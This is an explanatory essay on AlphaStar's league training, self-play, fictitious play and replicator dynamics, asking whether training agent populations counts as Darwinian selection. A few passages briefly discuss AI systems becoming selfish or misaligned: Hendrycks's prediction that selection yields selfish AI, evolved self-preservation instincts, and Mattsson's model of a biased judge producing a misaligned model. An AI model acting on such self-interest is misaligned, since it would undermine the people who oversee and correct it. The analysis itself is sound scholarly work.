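# League training and co-evolving agent populations: how close do they come to Darwinian selection?

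## What is league training, and when does a training process count as Darwinian?

League training is a machine learning method in which an AI agent learns a competitive task by playing against a pool of other agents. Some agents in the pool are still learning, while others are copies saved earlier in training. The name goes back to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy video game StarCraft II. Researchers have also trained other populations of agents, in some cases by copying the successful agents and deleting the rest. Whether evolutionary language accurately describes such training depends on what happens to the winners and losers, and on what one requires of a Darwinian process.

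### How an agent learns from a game

The agents are neural networks. A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. A network that chooses actions is a policy network, and its way of choosing is its policy. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses π for a policy and θ for its weights. The policy takes in an observation and gives each possible action a probability between 0 and 1. The environment then returns a reward, a number that is higher when the agent has done better by the designer's standard. The goal of training is to maximize the expected sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

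Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. The network has three weights, one for each move, which start equal, so at first it plays each move a third of the time. A win gives a reward of 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If the opponent plays rock 60 per cent of the time, and paper and scissors 20 per cent each, the average reward per game is 0.4 for paper (0.6 from beating rock, minus 0.2 from losing to scissors), 0 for rock and −0.4 for scissors.

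A gradient lists how fast the expected reward changes as each weight increases. In this game it is +0.13 for paper, −0.13 for scissors and 0 for rock. A gradient update moves each weight slightly in the direction that raises the expected reward. With the standard formula for turning weights into probabilities and a step size of 1, one update raises paper from 33 to about 38 per cent and lowers scissors to 29. After enough updates the network almost always plays paper, the best reply to this opponent. In real training the opponent's habits are unknown, so the program estimates the gradient from games already played.

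An agent trained against a fixed opponent learns to beat that opponent and little else. In self-play, the agent plays against its current self or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, a learner that plays paper meets a copy that also plays paper, so further updates push it towards scissors, and then possibly to rock and back to paper, since every move can be beaten. To keep old opponents available, the program can save a copy of the learner and stop updating it. This copy is called a frozen player, and the learners and frozen players together form the league.

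Zhang and colleagues reduce a wide range of these methods to one loop. The program draws opponents from a population of policies, trains a policy against them, adds the result to the population, measures how the members fare against one another, and resets the odds of drawing each opponent. The loop has no step that deletes a loser or duplicates a winner. A league can therefore become large and very strong while every agent in it leaves the same number of successors.

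### Reward and fitness

Reward is used to change the weights of one agent. Fitness, in the biological sense, is how many copies or descendants an agent leaves. The two are easy to confuse because engineers sometimes use the same score to update an agent's weights and to decide which agents to copy, but a training process can use either without the other.

Take 100 frozen players, of which 60 always play rock and 40 always play paper. None of them learns. After a round of matches an organiser replaces each rock player with one copy of itself and each paper player with two. The simplest mathematical model of natural selection, the replicator dynamics, covers this case. If a type makes up a share p of the population and leaves a offspring on average, while the other type leaves b, its share in the next generation is

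p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With p = 0.4, a = 2 and b = 1, the share of paper players rises to 0.57. The population has become better at beating rock, although no player in it has improved. In the earlier example, the single learner itself improved and the number of learners stayed the same.

Biologists use "fitness" in more than one way. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, separates realised fitness, the number of offspring an organism actually has, from fitness as a propensity. An organism with an equal chance of having no offspring or ten has an expected number of five, however many it actually has. Engineering papers often use "fitness" for the score that determines what a program copies. Such a score has an evolutionary effect only if copying actually depends on it.

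### Lewontin's conditions

The most widely cited test for evolution by natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. He worded it differently over the years, but the later versions have three parts:

- Variation: the members of a population differ in their traits.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
- Differential fitness: different variants leave different numbers of offspring, either at once or in later generations.

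The room of rock and paper players meets all of these conditions, since the players differ, the copies play as their originals did, and paper players leave more copies. Lewontin's account requires neither genes nor organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out that it also omits the struggle for existence, which was central for Darwin. The omission matters less when resources are plentiful. *Evolution and Natural Selection* uses the explosive growth of rabbits in colonial Australia to show that the less fit can increase along with the fit for a while. Once food or space runs short, one type can gain only if another loses. A training run with a fixed number of places for agents has that scarcity from the start.

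Lewontin's list also has known gaps, several of which bear directly on machine learning. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, considers a population in which one type dies of disease more often than another and nobody reproduces. The proportions change, but he regards pure culling as a part of natural selection that is insufficient alone. He also thinks it fruitless to argue over the exact boundary. Not all philosophers require reproduction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 2021 proposal by Papale that drops it from the conditions.

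There is a good reason to require reproduction, at least in the cases of most interest, because selection that only removes things cannot produce an eye. *Evolution and Natural Selection* describes a mutation that would complete an eye, but only in an animal that already has all the other genes for it. The mutation will probably never occur in one of these animals while they are rare, but it has many chances to do so once selection has multiplied them. Copying a strong agent several times and training each copy further gives a similar advantage, because the program then makes several attempts from a good starting point.

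Lewontin's wording would count it as natural selection if paper players left more copies only because the organiser mixed up the files. Godfrey-Smith therefore adds a causal requirement. In his revised summary, natural selection is change in a population due to inherited variation that causes different rates of reproduction. He refers to rates because a type that reproduces sooner can take over even when every individual has the same number of offspring.

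### More or less Darwinian

These conditions are easy to meet. In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith proposed comparing populations along several dimensions, so that some are clear examples of Darwinian evolution and others are marginal. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists the dimensions Godfrey-Smith names: fidelity of heredity, abundance of variation, competitive interaction within the population, continuity of the fitness landscape, and how much reproductive success depends on an individual's intrinsic character. Godfrey-Smith called the list incomplete. In a symposium on the book, Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, explain what goes wrong when some of these values are low.

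When copying fidelity is low, errors destroy useful traits faster than selection can accumulate them. Computers seem to have the opposite problem, because a program can copy a network's weights exactly, and a population of exact copies contains nothing new to select. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that selection needs copying that is very faithful but not perfect, and they ask where the mutations in AI systems would come from. In a population of learners, some of the variation arises because each copy keeps training and diverges from its original. This also weakens heredity somewhat. If a copy trains for so long that it plays no more like its parent than like any other agent, it has kept nothing useful from its parent.

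A fitness landscape shows how an individual's success changes with its traits. On a smooth landscape, small changes in traits bring small changes in success, and a population can improve step by step. On a rugged one, it gets stuck on poor combinations of traits because no series of small improvements leads away from them.

Intrinsic character is the extent to which an individual's reproductive success depends on its own features rather than on luck. A deer's long legs are intrinsic to it, unlike the lightning that strikes it. If reproduction depends mostly on luck, the population drifts. In a tournament, an agent can win by luck because it plays only a few matches or draws easy opponents, so a training program that copies winners on little evidence may be copying at random much of the time.

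Competitive interaction, which deserves more weight here than many summaries give it, is competition over reproduction: one individual's offspring come at the expense of another's. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) argues that such competition is a core attribute of the clearest cases of Darwinian populations. Agents may compete intensely in this sense for a limited number of places without ever meeting, and fighting each other in every game does not by itself count as such competition.

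None of these quantities is easy to measure. O'Connor imagines one population whose landscape is moderately smooth throughout and another whose landscape is half flat and half rugged. An average would give both the same score, although they would evolve quite differently, and it is not obvious that either score should count as "high" or "low". Godfrey-Smith responded to worries about measurement by claiming less precision and treating the space as an aid to thinking. The dimensions can show in what respect a training system falls short of a clear Darwinian case, but they can't be used to calculate what percentage Darwinian it is.

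### Why training a single agent falls short

In ordinary training there is one set of weights, and each update overwrites it. At any moment the population has a single member, with no rival variant and nothing that could die out. The Price equation, a general way of accounting for evolutionary change, makes the gap exact. Let z be a trait, such as the probability of playing paper, and let w be an agent's relative fitness, meaning its number of descendants divided by the population's average. Then

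change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

The covariance term is positive when agents with a high z leave more descendants. The second term is the average change in z between each agent and its descendants, weighted by how many descendants it has. If we treat the network after an update as the descendant of the network before it, then with one agent the covariance is zero and all of the improvement falls in the second term. The same is true of four agents trained side by side, as long as each has exactly one successor.

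Copying can raise the population's average beyond what learning alone achieves. Suppose the four agents play paper with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The program replaces the worst agent with a copy of the best, and a gradient update then adds 0.05 to every agent's probability. The new probabilities are 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55. The average has risen by 0.125, with 0.075 from copying and 0.05 from learning. The two contributions separate this cleanly only because every agent learned the same amount. If the successful agents also learn faster, the contributions mix, and Godfrey-Smith sees no principled reason to prefer one way of separating them. Changes between parent and offspring can even cancel the effect of selection. He discusses an example by Robert Brandon in which the fitter individuals reproduce more, but offspring tend to fall short of their parents, so the population stays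 the same.

Some writers nevertheless count gradient training as a kind of selection. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) does so for stochastic gradient descent, the common method of updating weights from random samples of the training data. On this view, the random sampling supplies variation, and the gradient's bias on that variation is no more of a problem than a breeder's influence on a herd. Godfrey-Smith also holds that natural selection can work on directed variation. But each version of the weights has one successor whether the last step helped or hurt, so there is no differential fitness.

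*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) looks for the population inside the network instead. The random initial weights contain many patterns, and training strengthens the useful ones while weakening others. But a useful pattern does not produce more patterns. *Evolution and Natural Selection* makes the same point about animals that learn by trial and error. A successful behaviour leaves no offspring, because the brain acts as a central mechanism that registers that the behaviour succeeded and generates similar behaviour later.

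Gradient-based training and Darwinian evolution are mathematically connected. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) derives gradient-based training methods from simulated Darwinian lineages, and it cites a 2021 result that random mutation of a network's weights approximates gradient descent in the presence of Gaussian noise. But the two can follow similar paths through different mechanisms, since a gradient update calculates a direction without having to produce variants and discard the worse ones, as mutation and selection must.

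### What to ask of a training system

The distinction matters because biologists usually explain self-interest in animals by selection for survival and reproduction. As Boudry and Friederich put it, an instinct for staying alive and gathering resources nearly always increases the number of offspring an individual rears or supports. The exceptions, such as insects that die defending the hive and parents that risk their lives for their young, can also be explained by the benefit to their own or their relatives' offspring. An agent that learned from reward alone has no ancestors that were selected in this way. It may still learn to avoid dying in a game because dying lowers its score, but that gives no reason to expect the wider self-interest of an evolved animal.

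To find out how much of the biological explanation carries over, one can put the same questions to each system:

1. What varies? It may be the agents' weights, the settings of their training, or the tasks they face.
2. What does the system copy? A frozen player that serves only as an opponent has no descendants unless a learner later starts from its weights.
3. What does it discard? An agent that loses a match, or dies in a simulated world, may lose nothing but reward if its weights live on elsewhere.
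4. Does fitness depend on the other agents? Playing against rivals makes an agent's reward depend on them, but its number of copies may depend on something else.
5. Who controls the copying? Lewontin's conditions can hold whether an organism reproduces by itself or an engineer's program copies it, but control over reproduction is the usual mark of domestication, and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's prediction that natural selection will make AI systems selfish depends heavily on who has it.

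## What changes when an agent's score depends on the other agents?

In the earlier example of rock and paper players, the organiser gave each paper player two successors and each rock player one, whatever the mix of players. In a real contest, paper does well only while there are rock players to beat. Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a type's fitness depends on how common each type is. Scores that depend on the mix in this way can make both evolution and learning cycle through the same strategies, but they do not by themselves make a training process Darwinian.

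### The replicator equation

Let xᵢ be the share of type i in a population, fᵢ its fitness and f̄ the population's average fitness. The replicator equation is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

A type spreads if it does better than average. The change in its share is also proportional to its current share, because a common type has more members to reproduce. This rule is the continuous-time version of the formula for p′ in the previous section.

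Suppose half of a population always plays rock, 30 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Each type's fitness is its average score against the whole population.

| Type | Share | Fitness | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Paper | 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 | +0.09 |
| Scissors | 0.2 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | −0.04 |

Paper spreads at first, while the other two decline. But the fitness of scissors equals paper's share minus rock's share, so scissors start to spread once paper outnumbers rock. Paper declines once scissors outnumber rock, and rock recovers once scissors outnumber paper. The three fitnesses always sum to zero, which keeps the product of the three shares constant (0.03 here). The population therefore cycles back to its starting shares, with each share varying between about 18 and 52 per cent.

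Average fitness stays at zero throughout the cycle, since every win is another agent's loss. The population keeps changing without getting better at the game. With fixed fitnesses, as in the organiser's room, the same equation makes paper take over because its fitness is always above average, and average fitness rises until it does.

The closed loop also depends on change being continuous. If the population reproduces in separate rounds, the product of the shares shrinks a little each round and the swings get wider. In a finite population, one type may eventually die out. If scissors die out first, nothing left can beat paper, so paper takes over permanently, although it was never the better strategy. Training programs that copy agents use rounds and small populations, so they run this risk.

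### Why self-play forgets, and what fictitious self-play does about it

A single learner in plain self-play can go round the loop described in the previous section. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play works if an agent that beats the version just before it also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the first version plays rock, the second paper and the third scissors. Each new version beats the one before it, but the third loses to the first. The learner has forgotten how to beat rock because nothing in its recent training rewarded it for doing so. DeepMind measured this kind of forgetting while developing AlphaStar.

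Fictitious self-play deals with this by training the learner against the average of all its past policies. It is based on fictitious play, a 1951 method for solving games. Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors starts with rock, then always chooses the best reply to its whole history, keeping its current move if there is a tie. It plays paper three times, which makes its history one quarter rock and three quarters paper, so scissors becomes the best reply. It then plays scissors six times, rock nine times and paper twelve times. The learner keeps cycling, but each run is only three games longer than the last, while the history behind it grows much faster. Each run therefore shifts the average less, and the average approaches one third for each move.

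That even mixture is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The latest policy, however, is always a single move, which anyone who knows it can beat. Fictitious self-play approaches the equilibrium only in the average of its policies, and that average is hard to represent with neural networks because averaging two networks' weights does not generally average their behaviour. A league can avoid this problem by drawing opponents from its frozen players. Drawing them all equally often wastes games on opponents the learner already beats easily, so AlphaStar's prioritised version (PFSP) draws more useful ones more often.

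Balduzzi and colleagues compared plain self-play with three methods that train against a population, using two games about dividing limited resources. In one of them, Colonel Blotto, each player spreads ten coins over three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there than the opponent. Self-play did worst in both games, but this comparison set its final agent against whole populations. When the researchers counted all the agents self-play had produced, the gap narrowed in the other game, and in Blotto self-play slightly beat the method that trains against the population's uniform average. So part of the advantage of population methods probably comes from keeping the old agents.

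### The transitive and cyclic parts of a game

Most games are less circular than rock-paper-scissors. In chess, for example, a grandmaster beats a club player, the club player beats a beginner, and the grandmaster beats the beginner. Balduzzi and colleagues study two-player games in which both sides have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss. They prove that any such game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating, and an agent's score against another is its own rating minus the other's. In the cyclic part, each agent's scores against all the others add up to zero.

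For example, suppose agent A beats B in 90 per cent of games, B beats C in 90 per cent, and A beats C in only 40 per cent. Subtracting 50 per cent from each gives scores of +0.4, +0.4 and −0.1. An agent's rating is its average score against all three agents, counting 0 against itself. A is rated 0.1, B 0 and C −0.1, so A has the highest rating even though it loses more often than not to C, which has the lowest. The differences between these ratings account for 0.1 of A's score against B, 0.1 of B's against C and 0.2 of A's against C. Subtracting them leaves +0.3, +0.3 and −0.3, which is a pure rock-paper-scissors loop.

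The balance between the two parts determines which training method makes sense. In a purely transitive game, the choice of opponent doesn't affect which agent is best, so one fixed opponent is enough in principle, but a learner soon outgrows a weak one. Under the Elo rating system used in chess, the learning signal is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning. At p = 0.99, the signal is about 25 times weaker than at p = 0.5. Self-play avoids this by always supplying an opponent of equal strength, which may be why it has worked so well in chess and Go.

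In a purely cyclic game, no agent is best, so Balduzzi and colleagues measure the performance of populations instead of individuals. They compare two populations by calculating the expected score when each uses the best mixture of its members against the other. Adding an agent with an effective new style of play can improve a population by this measure even if that agent is no better than the others on average.

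### How large and how varied a population must be

Most games that people play have both parts, and the balance seems to change with skill. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that these games are shaped like a spinning top, where height is strength and width is the number of strategies at that strength that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the top and bottom because there are few ways to play almost perfectly or to lose to everybody, and wide in the middle because there are a huge number of ways to be mediocre.

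In their simplified model, strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and all cycles lie within a layer. A training program keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a new strategy that beats all the current members. If the population contains an entire layer, the new strategy must come from a higher one, because a strategy in that layer would have to beat itself and a strategy from a lower layer would lose. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the program reaches the top if the population is at least as large as the layer of its strongest member, provided that this member is above the widest layer. If all the members are below the widest layer, the population must be at least as large as that layer.

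This requirement can be impossible to meet in real games. In Go, Czarnecki and colleagues construct a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The players first use their stones to signal which strategy they are following, then win or resign according to a table agreed in advance. Nobody would play this way, but the strategies exist, and no population could cover them all. A training program can avoid the problem by starting above the widest part, for example by first imitating human players. Engineers can't use the theorem to calculate how large a population they need, because finding the width of a layer would require searching the whole game.

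The researchers also tested the idea on samples of about 1,000 agents each from games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on tiny boards. They started with the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled without getting stronger. Larger ones got stronger before getting stuck in cycles, and above a critical size nearly all of them reached the best strategies. No population size helped in a purely cyclic game, and a single agent was enough in a purely transitive one.

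Czarnecki and colleagues have weaker evidence for StarCraft II. It comes from 900 agents produced by AlphaStar's training, in which later agents had learned to beat earlier ones. The researchers acknowledge that the shape they found describes these agents and may not describe the game itself.

The theorem concerns which strategies the population includes, so duplicates do not count. Balduzzi and colleagues make a similar point by adding a second scissors player to a population of rock, paper and scissors. The range of outcomes that the population can achieve by mixing its members stays the same. In the replicator equation, however, the extra copy raises the share of scissors and changes the fitness of rock and paper. Copying winners, which is central to Darwinian selection, can therefore reduce the variety that a league needs. If the number of places is fixed, each copy replaces an agent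 that might have played differently, at least until further training makes the copy different too.

Balduzzi and colleagues found that training each useful agent only against those it already beats or draws with can preserve variety. Training agents against opponents that beat them can make them more alike. Rock, for example, becomes more like scissors as it learns to do better against paper, and training all three this way makes them more similar. The agents trained against opponents they already beat or drew with formed the best population in both games tested. The researchers warn that the method can also fill a population with narrow specialists if every agent has a weakness that no other agent shares.

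### When a learner follows the replicator equation

In the replicator equation, xᵢ can be either the share of a type in a population or the probability that one learner chooses move i. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, showed that a simple learning model from psychology follows the equation when its steps become very small and frequent.

In one version of the model, known as Cross's rule, every payoff u lies between 0 and 1. After choosing move i, the learner raises the probability of that move by θu(1 − xᵢ), where θ is a small step size, and lowers the probability of every other move j by θuxⱼ. Move i gains when the learner chooses it, which happens with probability xᵢ, and loses a little whenever the learner chooses something else. Adding these up gives an average change of

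θxᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

where fᵢ is now the average payoff of move i and f̄ the learner's average payoff. This is the replicator equation multiplied by the step size, although nothing has reproduced.

The match holds for the average change and for limited periods, but over longer periods chance can lead the learner elsewhere. Ianni (2011) notes that a learner using Cross's rule may fail to learn even a strict Nash equilibrium, in which switching to any other move would lower its payoff. Every positive payoff reinforces the move that earned it, so an early run of a poor move can lead the learner to keep choosing it.

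The gradient updates used for neural networks come close to the replicator equation but do not quite match it. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, consider a learner that faces a single decision, has a separate weight for each move and sees what every move would have earned. With step size η, the two rules change the weight of move i by

- ordinary gradient update: ηxᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)
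- replicator equation: η(fᵢ − f̄)

In the previous section's example, paper earned 0.4 more than the average and had a probability of one third, so the extra factor xᵢ reduced its gradient to 0.13. While all the moves are equally likely, the two rules differ only in speed. But suppose the learner has come to play rock 99 per cent of the time and paper 1 per cent. Against the same opponent, an ordinary update with a step size of 1 raises paper's weight by about 0.004, while the replicator rule raises it by about 0.4.

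A gradient learner is therefore slow to return to a move it has almost abandoned. This matters most in cyclic games, where an abandoned move is likely to become useful again. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with uneven payoffs, Hennes and colleagues found that a replicator learner's average policy approached the Nash equilibrium, while an ordinary gradient learner's stopped short of it. They proposed a training method, also called Neural Replicator Dynamics, that leaves out the extra factor.

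For deep networks the equivalence breaks down further. A network uses the same weights in many situations, so an update that makes a move more likely in one may also change what the network does in another. The method of Hennes and colleagues applies the replicator rule only at the network's output and ordinary gradients everywhere else. Their exact result also assumes that the learner sees the payoff of every move, whereas real agents usually see only the result of the move they made. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that with this limited feedback, the replicator method and the ordinary policy gradient differ substantially, even though their average updates are nearly the same. The replicator method has to magnify the results of rare moves to compensate for seeing them so seldom, and this makes its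 updates more erratic. In the ordinary gradient, this correction cancels out.

Even so, training one network can look much like selection. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, taught a small language model to answer sometimes as "Alice" and sometimes as "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. The model went from using each name about half the time to answering almost always as Alice. Its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40 per cent to zero, although the questions were the same apart from the label.

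In a simplified mathematical model with fixed policies, Barzdukas and colleagues show that ordinary gradient training follows a "warped" version of the replicator equation. Inferior policies disappear under both equations. If two policies are equally good, the replicator equation preserves the ratio between them, but gradient training favours whichever was more common at the start. One policy spreads at another's expense within a single network, and each version of that network has exactly one successor.

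The replicator equation alone is therefore poor evidence that a process is Darwinian. Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment*, uses it to model training in which human judges choose between the outputs of two AI models. Both models become aligned when the judge is unbiased, but one becomes misaligned when the judge is strongly biased. Mattsson chose the equation partly because it resembles gradient descent, and did not derive it from the training of a network. The results may still be a useful guide to incentives, but they do not show that the training involves reproduction or inheritance.

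### Selection and population-dependent scores are separate matters

A score that depends on the other agents is not sufficient for Darwinian selection. In self-play, an agent's score depends entirely on the population. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the reward for playing paper depends on how often the opponent, a copy of the agent, plays rock. But each version of the agent has exactly one successor, whether it wins or loses, so there is no differential fitness.

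This dependence isn't necessary for Darwinian selection either. In a population of bacteria living with a constant dose of an antibiotic, resistant cells might double in number every hour while the number of susceptible cells stays the same. Neither rate depends on which other cells are present. If one cell in a thousand is resistant at the start, about half are resistant after ten hours. The cells vary, pass on their resistance and leave different numbers of offspring, so Lewontin's conditions hold. The resistant cells' growth advantage over the population average shrinks as they become common, because they raise that average, but they always multiply faster than the susceptible cells.

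Real bacteria are often less independent than this. Some resistant cells break down the drug around them, which protects their susceptible neighbours, so resistance gives less of an advantage as it becomes more common. Selection is then frequency-dependent, but it is natural selection in either case.

If a training program tests every agent against the same frozen opponents and copies the best ones, the copies face the same test as the originals did. If it instead copies agents based on their results against one another, the copying changes the population that the copies will face. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, agents that play paper get copied because they beat rock, but their copies may find few rock players left to beat.

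## How does AlphaStar's league work, and does it select among its agents?

In AlphaStar's league, an agent's reward depends on which other agents it plays, but winning does not give it more descendants. DeepMind presented two versions in 2019. The first, announced in January, left more room for selection because new agents branched off from existing ones. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe the second in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

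StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, put up buildings and train armies. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and call for different strategies. Players see enemy units only when their own units are close enough. A game lasts about ten minutes, and at each step an agent has around 10²⁶ possible actions. The game has many strategies that beat one another in cycles.

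### Starting from human games

Before the agents play each other, they learn to imitate people. Vinyals and colleagues trained one network for each race on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent, then trained it further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. The resulting agents played better than 84 per cent of ranked human players.

Reinforcement learning alone would have struggled to get this far. A learner that has mastered ground units will at first do worse if it builds aircraft, because it does not yet know how to use them. To discover that aircraft are worthwhile, it would have to find the right sequence of actions by chance over thousands of steps.

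In the league, an agent receives a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount for the length of the game. Training also penalizes the agent when its action probabilities move away from those of the imitation agent. Main agents are often also rewarded for staying close to a strategy drawn from a human game, described by the first 20 buildings and units and by everything the player built during the game.

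The researchers tested how much this human material contributes. An agent trained without any of it reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's easiest built-in opponent. An agent trained only by imitation reached 936. Reinforcement learning starting from that agent's weights raised the rating only to 1,020, but adding the penalty raised it to 1,400, and adding the human strategies raised it to 1,540. Much of the variety that competition among the agents acts on therefore comes from human players.

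### The twelve learners

The league has twelve learners. Each race has one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. All four start with the weights of that race's imitation agent. From time to time the program saves a copy of a learner as a frozen player.

| Learner | Opponents | When the program saves a copy | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3) | 35% self-play, 50% all frozen players, 15% main-agent copies it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | It continues learning |
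| Main exploiter (3) | Current main agents or their frozen copies | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | It always restarts from the imitation weights |
| League exploiter (6) | All frozen players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | It restarts from the imitation weights with a probability of 25% |

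A learner processes about 50,000 steps a second, so 2 billion steps take around 11 hours. At that speed a main exploiter restarts at least once a day. A league exploiter restarts after four saved copies on average, or about every two days.

For a main agent, self-play means games against the current main agents of all three races. If it has no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to practise against, the remaining 15 per cent of its games are also self-play. A main exploiter looks for a way to beat the current main agents. If it wins fewer than 20 per cent of its games, it has little to learn from, so the program can first match it against older copies of them. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat.

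An exploiter's strategy, such as a very early attack, may defeat a main agent that has never met it but lose badly to an opponent that expects it. The main agent learns a defence by playing against a frozen copy of the exploiter in training. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), its October announcement of the later version, compares exploiters to friends who help a player improve by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat everyone.

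An exploiter's reward depends on winning its own games, and it benefits the main agent only because the program chooses both agents' opponents. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster* quotes DeepMind as saying that exploiters "take one for the team", which is misleading if taken to mean that they give something up.

### How the league chooses opponents

Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) gives a learner more games against the opponents that are most useful to it. Let x be the learner's win rate against a frozen player B. The program draws B with probability

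P(B) = f(x) / (sum of f over all the candidates)

where f is a weighting function. The default is f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, which favours opponents that the learner seldom beats. A higher exponent p concentrates the games on the hardest of them. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents at about the learner's own level. The league uses it for main exploiters and for main agents that are struggling, since either could waste many games on opponents that are far too strong.

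Suppose a learner has three possible opponents and beats them in 90, 50 and 20 per cent of games. With p = 2, the two rules give these shares:

| Win rate x | (1 − x)² | Share of games | x(1 − x) | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% | 0.16 | 32% |

The default rule matters most when a damaging strategy is rare. Suppose a main agent faces a league of 100 frozen players and wins 95 per cent of its games against 99 of them, but only 10 per cent against the other, a saved exploiter. If it drew opponents with equal probability, it would meet the exploiter in 1 per cent of its games and still win 94 per cent overall, so training would put little pressure on it to change. Under the default weighting of (1 − x)², the exploiter takes up 77 per cent of its games. If the main agent then learns to win 90 per cent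 of them, the exploiter's share drops to about 4 per cent.

Training against equally weighted opponents improves the learner's average result. The default rule comes closer to improving its worst result, which is a better goal in a game where a strong player can have one glaring weakness.

### How well it worked

The league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues then entered the three main agents on Battle.net, the game's official online service, under anonymous accounts and with limits on how fast they could act. The final agents placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players and reached Grandmaster, the game's highest tier, with all three races. In the last round of testing, they won 25 of 30 games as Protoss and 18 of 30 with each of the other two races.

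These games were mostly against people who had no chance to study the agent. The researchers note that the test did not measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

AlphaStar's developers ran smaller experiments, with one map and only Protoss players, to find out which parts of the league mattered. Each experiment was limited to 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of what a learner would take in 44 days. With main agents alone, the main agent reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

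The league as a whole improved more. Vinyals and colleagues measured this with relative population performance, which is based on Balduzzi and colleagues' way of comparing populations by their best mixtures of players. A higher score means that a league is harder to exploit. The score rose from 6 per cent with main agents alone to 35 per cent with main exploiters added and 62 per cent with both kinds of exploiter. But this measure counts the exploiters as members of the league, so it partly reflects the benefit of having unusual players available. The main agents' own ratings are better evidence of what those agents learned.

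Those ratings may also have favoured main agents that had trained against league exploiters, because the test opponents included 20 similar exploiters from the full league. The larger leagues had more learners, so the experiment supports adding exploiters but does not show that they are the best use of a fixed amount of computing.

Another set of experiments used only main agents and compared ways of choosing their opponents. These experiments measured forgetting by an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

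| Opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past players, equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play made the agent strong quickly, but the agent lost more than half its games against some older version of itself. Adding prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) removed most of this forgetting and hardly changed the agent's rating. PFSP alone prevented forgetting about as well but produced a much weaker agent after the same number of steps.

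The full league shows a similar division between progress and cycles. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, and nearly all the cycles involved exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles, with win rates of at least 70 per cent, that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. Nine of the twelve learners were exploiters, but that alone would not make such cycles 15,000 times as common.

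### Does winning lead to copying?

The league easily meets two of Lewontin's three conditions, variation and heredity, because its agents differ and the copies play exactly as their originals did. The remaining condition is differential fitness.

The three main agents cannot differ in fitness, because the program saves a copy of each at fixed intervals and none can replace another. Each continues learning from its own weights whether it has been winning or losing. In terms of the Price equation, all of their improvement comes from learning rather than selection.

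Main exploiters' results do affect when the program saves and resets them, so a successful one loses its accumulated learning sooner. Suppose one exploiter beats all the main agents in over 70 per cent of games after 8 hours, while another never does. The program saves the first after 8 hours and the second after about 22. Each leaves one frozen copy, and each learner then returns to the same imitation weights.

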